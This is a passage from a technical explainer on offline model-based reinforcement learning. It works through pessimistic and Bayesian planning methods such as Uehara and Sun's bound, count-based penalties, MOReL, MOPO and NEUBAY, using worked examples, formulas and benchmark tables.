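The second step holds because π̂ has the highest worst-case return. What remains is one model's error about the comparison policy π′, and the simulation lemma bounds it by the model error along the path of π′. Every model in U fits the log well, so its average squared error under ν is small, of the order of ln(|𝓜|/δ)/n for a class of |𝓜| models and n records. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result for rewards between 0 and 1 is

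J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ c/(1−γ)² · √( C(π′) ln(c₂|𝓜|/δ) / n )

where c and c₂ are constants. C(π′) is the largest value, over models in the class, of the average squared error along the path of π′ divided by the average squared error in the log. It is never larger than the ordinary coverage ratio, and it can be much smaller because it takes account of what the model can infer.

In the earlier example of a fan whose cooling effect is proportional to its speed, suppose half the records are at 20% speed and half at 40%. The noise is Gaussian with known variance, and only the proportion is unknown. An error in the proportion then causes an error in the predicted mean that grows with speed. For a policy that always runs at 60%, the ordinary ratio is infinite, but C(π′) is at most 60² divided by the average of 20² and 40², or 3.6.

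Uehara and Sun assume that the records are independent draws from ν, that the reward function is known and that the true dynamics belong to the class. For an infinite class, a measure of its complexity replaces |𝓜|. Under these assumptions, the guarantee holds in every environment in the class and for all comparison policies simultaneously, including policies with memory. The guarantee does not apply if the true dynamics lie outside the class, as they did for the linear helicopter models.

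The method is also hard to run. The limit on likelihood applies to the log as a whole, so the worst model can fit the data for one state-action pair badly if it fits the rest well enough. A program therefore can't find the worst case separately for each pair, which it could do with Petrik and colleagues' uncertainty set. Uehara and Sun describe the optimisation as computationally inefficient.

### Penalties based on counts

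For a finite table, a planner can be pessimistic at almost no extra cost. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, change only the planning update:

Q(s,a) ← max{ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) − b(s,a), 0 }

V(s) is the highest Q-value in state s. The penalty b(s,a) is the larger of

√( ℓ · Var(V)/N(s,a) ) and 2ℓ/((1−γ)N(s,a))

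with a cap at 1/(1−γ) and a small addition of 5 divided by the size of the log. Var(V) is the variance of the next state's value in the fitted model, and ℓ is a constant times a logarithm. An action with no records gets the maximum penalty and a value of zero, so it is worth as much as HALT.

This penalty is more selective than RaMDP's because the variance is small when the possible next states have similar values, as in the two-state room.

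The assumptions are a finite set of states and actions, independent records, known rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of at least ½. With high probability, the policy is then within ε of the best once the total number of records is of the order of

|S| C / ((1−γ)³ ε²)

up to a logarithm, where C is the best policy's coverage ratio or its smaller, clipped version. An earlier analysis by Rashidinejad and colleagues had (1−γ)⁵ in the denominator, which is 100 times as many records at γ = 0.9. Li and colleagues saved this factor by using the variance and by reusing the whole log in every round of planning instead of splitting it into fresh batches. They also prove that no method can improve on this scaling by more than a logarithmic factor.

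For a table with 1,000 states, four actions, a coverage ratio of 2, γ = 0.9 and a permitted loss of 1, the formula gives 2 million records, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Uehara and Sun's general bound gives 80 billion for the same table.

The constants that Li and colleagues give as sufficient multiply the 2 million by about 3 million. In the room, with 1,000 records and the proof's constant, every penalty reaches its cap, so all the values are zero and the planner has no basis for choosing between settings. A pair would need more than 3,500 records before its penalty fell below the cap. The theorem establishes how the amount of data must grow with the size of the problem, but anyone using the method on a log of ordinary length has to choose a much smaller penalty, to which the proof's guarantee doesn't apply.

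### Disagreement in place of a guarantee

MOReL's theorem requires a guaranteed limit on the model error at every known pair. Counts provide such a limit for a tabular model, but neural networks have no comparable formula. In their experiments, Kidambi and colleagues therefore trained four networks on the same log, each with different starting weights and a different order of training examples. They marked a pair as unknown if any two networks' predictions were further apart than a threshold.

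Disagreement between the networks is a reasonable warning sign, because they tend to extrapolate differently where they have little data. Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy. If four networks all learn from the two lucky records of low fan, they may all predict that the room will cool. They also share any error that comes from the form of the model, such as the missing time delay in the helicopter task. The threshold is a distance between predicted states and has no fixed relation to α, which is a distance between distributions, so the practical version of MOReL has no worst-case guarantee.

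MOReL still behaved much as the theory predicts. As training went on, the return in the pessimistic model closely followed the real return and never exceeded it by much. MOReL's final return was also lower with logs from an untrained random policy (2,354 on Hopper and 1,001 on Ant) than with logs from a partly trained one (3,642 and 3,663). This is consistent with Corollary 2, because a random policy's log is likely to miss much of what a good policy does.

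Other methods subtract a penalty from the reward in uncertain regions and let the simulated run continue. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* compares MOReL with MOPO, a method of this kind from the same year. MOPO's simulated runs typically last one to five steps, while MOReL's last up to 500. HALT makes long runs less dangerous because a policy cannot gain from the model's errors after it enters an unknown region.

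Pessimistic methods can also score well on benchmarks for the wrong reason. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained several pessimistic methods on standard logs after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or negated true rewards. The resulting policies often did much better than the policy that produced the log, and in some cases beat policies trained on the true rewards.

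MOReL's changed model shows how this can happen. If every recorded reward is zero and HALT pays −κ per step, a policy's return is

−κγ/(1−γ) · E[γ^T_π]

where T_π is now the time to the first unknown action in the model. The best plan is to put off unknown actions for as long as possible. On Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls, so a policy that stays within the data also tends to stay upright, which is most of the task. The team proves that a whole group of methods has this tendency, including MOReL and Uehara and Sun's, if the pessimism is strong enough.

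A high score on such a log therefore doesn't show that a method's uncertainty estimates are accurate, or even that it made good use of the rewards. The team recommends repeating each test with wrong rewards to separate the effect of the rewards from that of pessimism. They also warn that if a log mostly shows behaviour the operator wants to avoid, pessimism pulls the new policy towards that behaviour, even when the rewards are right.

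### Averaging over plausible models

Worst-case planning doesn't account for how likely the worst case is or for the value of what a policy could learn after deployment. In a simpler version of the earlier two-armed machine, action a gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, and action b gives either 0 at every step or 1 at every step. The log contains only action a, and γ = 0.9.

| Plan | Return if b pays 1 | Return if b pays 0 | Average if equally likely | Worst case |
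|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Try b once, then keep the better action | 10 | 4.5 | 7.25 | 4.5 |

A planner that maximises the worst-case return never tries b. A Bayesian planner uses the log to update a prior over models, then maximises the average return over the resulting posterior. Here it would try b whenever the chance that b is better exceeds one in eleven.

The objection is strongest against judging plans by their worst return. If plans are judged instead by their worst loss relative to the best policy, trying b is also the cautious choice, because it risks losing 0.5, while always choosing a risks losing 5. But if a bad b broke the machine and ended all reward, trying it would risk losing 5, and a Bayesian planner would try b only if it was more likely than not to be good.

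Uehara and Sun show that a Bayesian planner can do without an explicit penalty. In the simplest version, the planner draws one model M from the posterior and follows its best policy, π_M. Given the log, M and the true dynamics have the same distribution. So for any lower bound L(π) on a policy's return that depends only on the log, L(π_M) and L(π⋆) have the same average, and

E[J(π⋆) − J(π_M)] = E[J(π⋆) − L(π⋆)] + E[L(π_M) − J(π_M)]

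If L is a valid lower bound, the last term is at most zero. The average loss is then no more than the amount by which L underestimates the best policy's value, so only the data's coverage of the best policy matters, as in worst-case planning. The planner never has to calculate L, which appears only in the proof. The full algorithm draws a new model before each small change to the policy, which makes it hard for the policy to keep exploiting any one model's errors.

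This guarantee holds on average over environments drawn from the prior, so it gives no protection in an environment that is unlikely under the prior. In the original two-action example, suppose the prior gives b a 90% chance of leading to a reward of 1 forever, but b actually leads to zero. The planner picks b 90% of the time and loses 4.05 on average, while MOReL would lose nothing.

NEUBAY, the Bayesian method described earlier, treats 100 neural networks as equally likely models. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* proves that Bayesian planning beats worst-case planning by a definite margin on logs as lopsided as the one in the table. The proof covers only logs of that kind, and NEUBAY itself has no worst-case guarantee.

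NEUBAY set seven new best scores on benchmarks, but only three of those gains were statistically significant. Its average was below that of the best pessimistic model-based method in all four groups of tasks. The gap was small on D4RL's locomotion tasks (80.1 against 83.6) and large on AntMaze (28.8 against 64.9), where a four-legged robot navigates a maze. NEUBAY was among the best methods on ten of the 18 logs with low-quality data or moderate coverage, but on only three of the 15 with narrow coverage.

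The same paper tested the effect of adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY or removing its memory. The last two rows leave out tasks on which NEUBAY scored about zero.

| Tasks | NEUBAY | With a moderate penalty (0.2) | With a heavy penalty (5) | Without memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 logs | 80.1 | 80.4 | 57.4 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL locomotion, 9 logs | 64.7 | 59.8 | 42.5 | 66.8 |
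| Robot hand, 3 logs | 42.2 | 34.2 | 34.1 | 36.4 |
| AntMaze, 4 logs | 43.2 | 3.2 | 12.0 | 1.3 |

Heavy pessimism clearly hurt on average, but results varied between logs. On one Hopper log, a well-chosen penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Memory was essential in the mazes but made little difference in the locomotion tasks, so adapting during deployment can't explain much of NEUBAY's locomotion performance.

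The team chose two of NEUBAY's settings for each log by measuring returns in the real environment, as is common in this field. An operator with only a log can't do that, and RaMDP's penalty has the same problem. The team suggests using the learned posterior to choose settings in future.

Some recent work combines averaging with pessimism. The paper describes a 2026 tree-search method by Chen and colleagues that plans over a Bayesian mixture of models but keeps an uncertainty penalty. It also cites a 2025 analysis of simple repeated choices by Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvári, in which optimism could beat pessimism after deployment, depending on how many interactions remained. The number of remaining interactions also matters in the choice between a and b. If only the next reward counted, b would need a better than even chance of being good, instead of one in eleven. NEUBAY's developers suggest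 restoring the uncertainty penalty for safety-critical uses.
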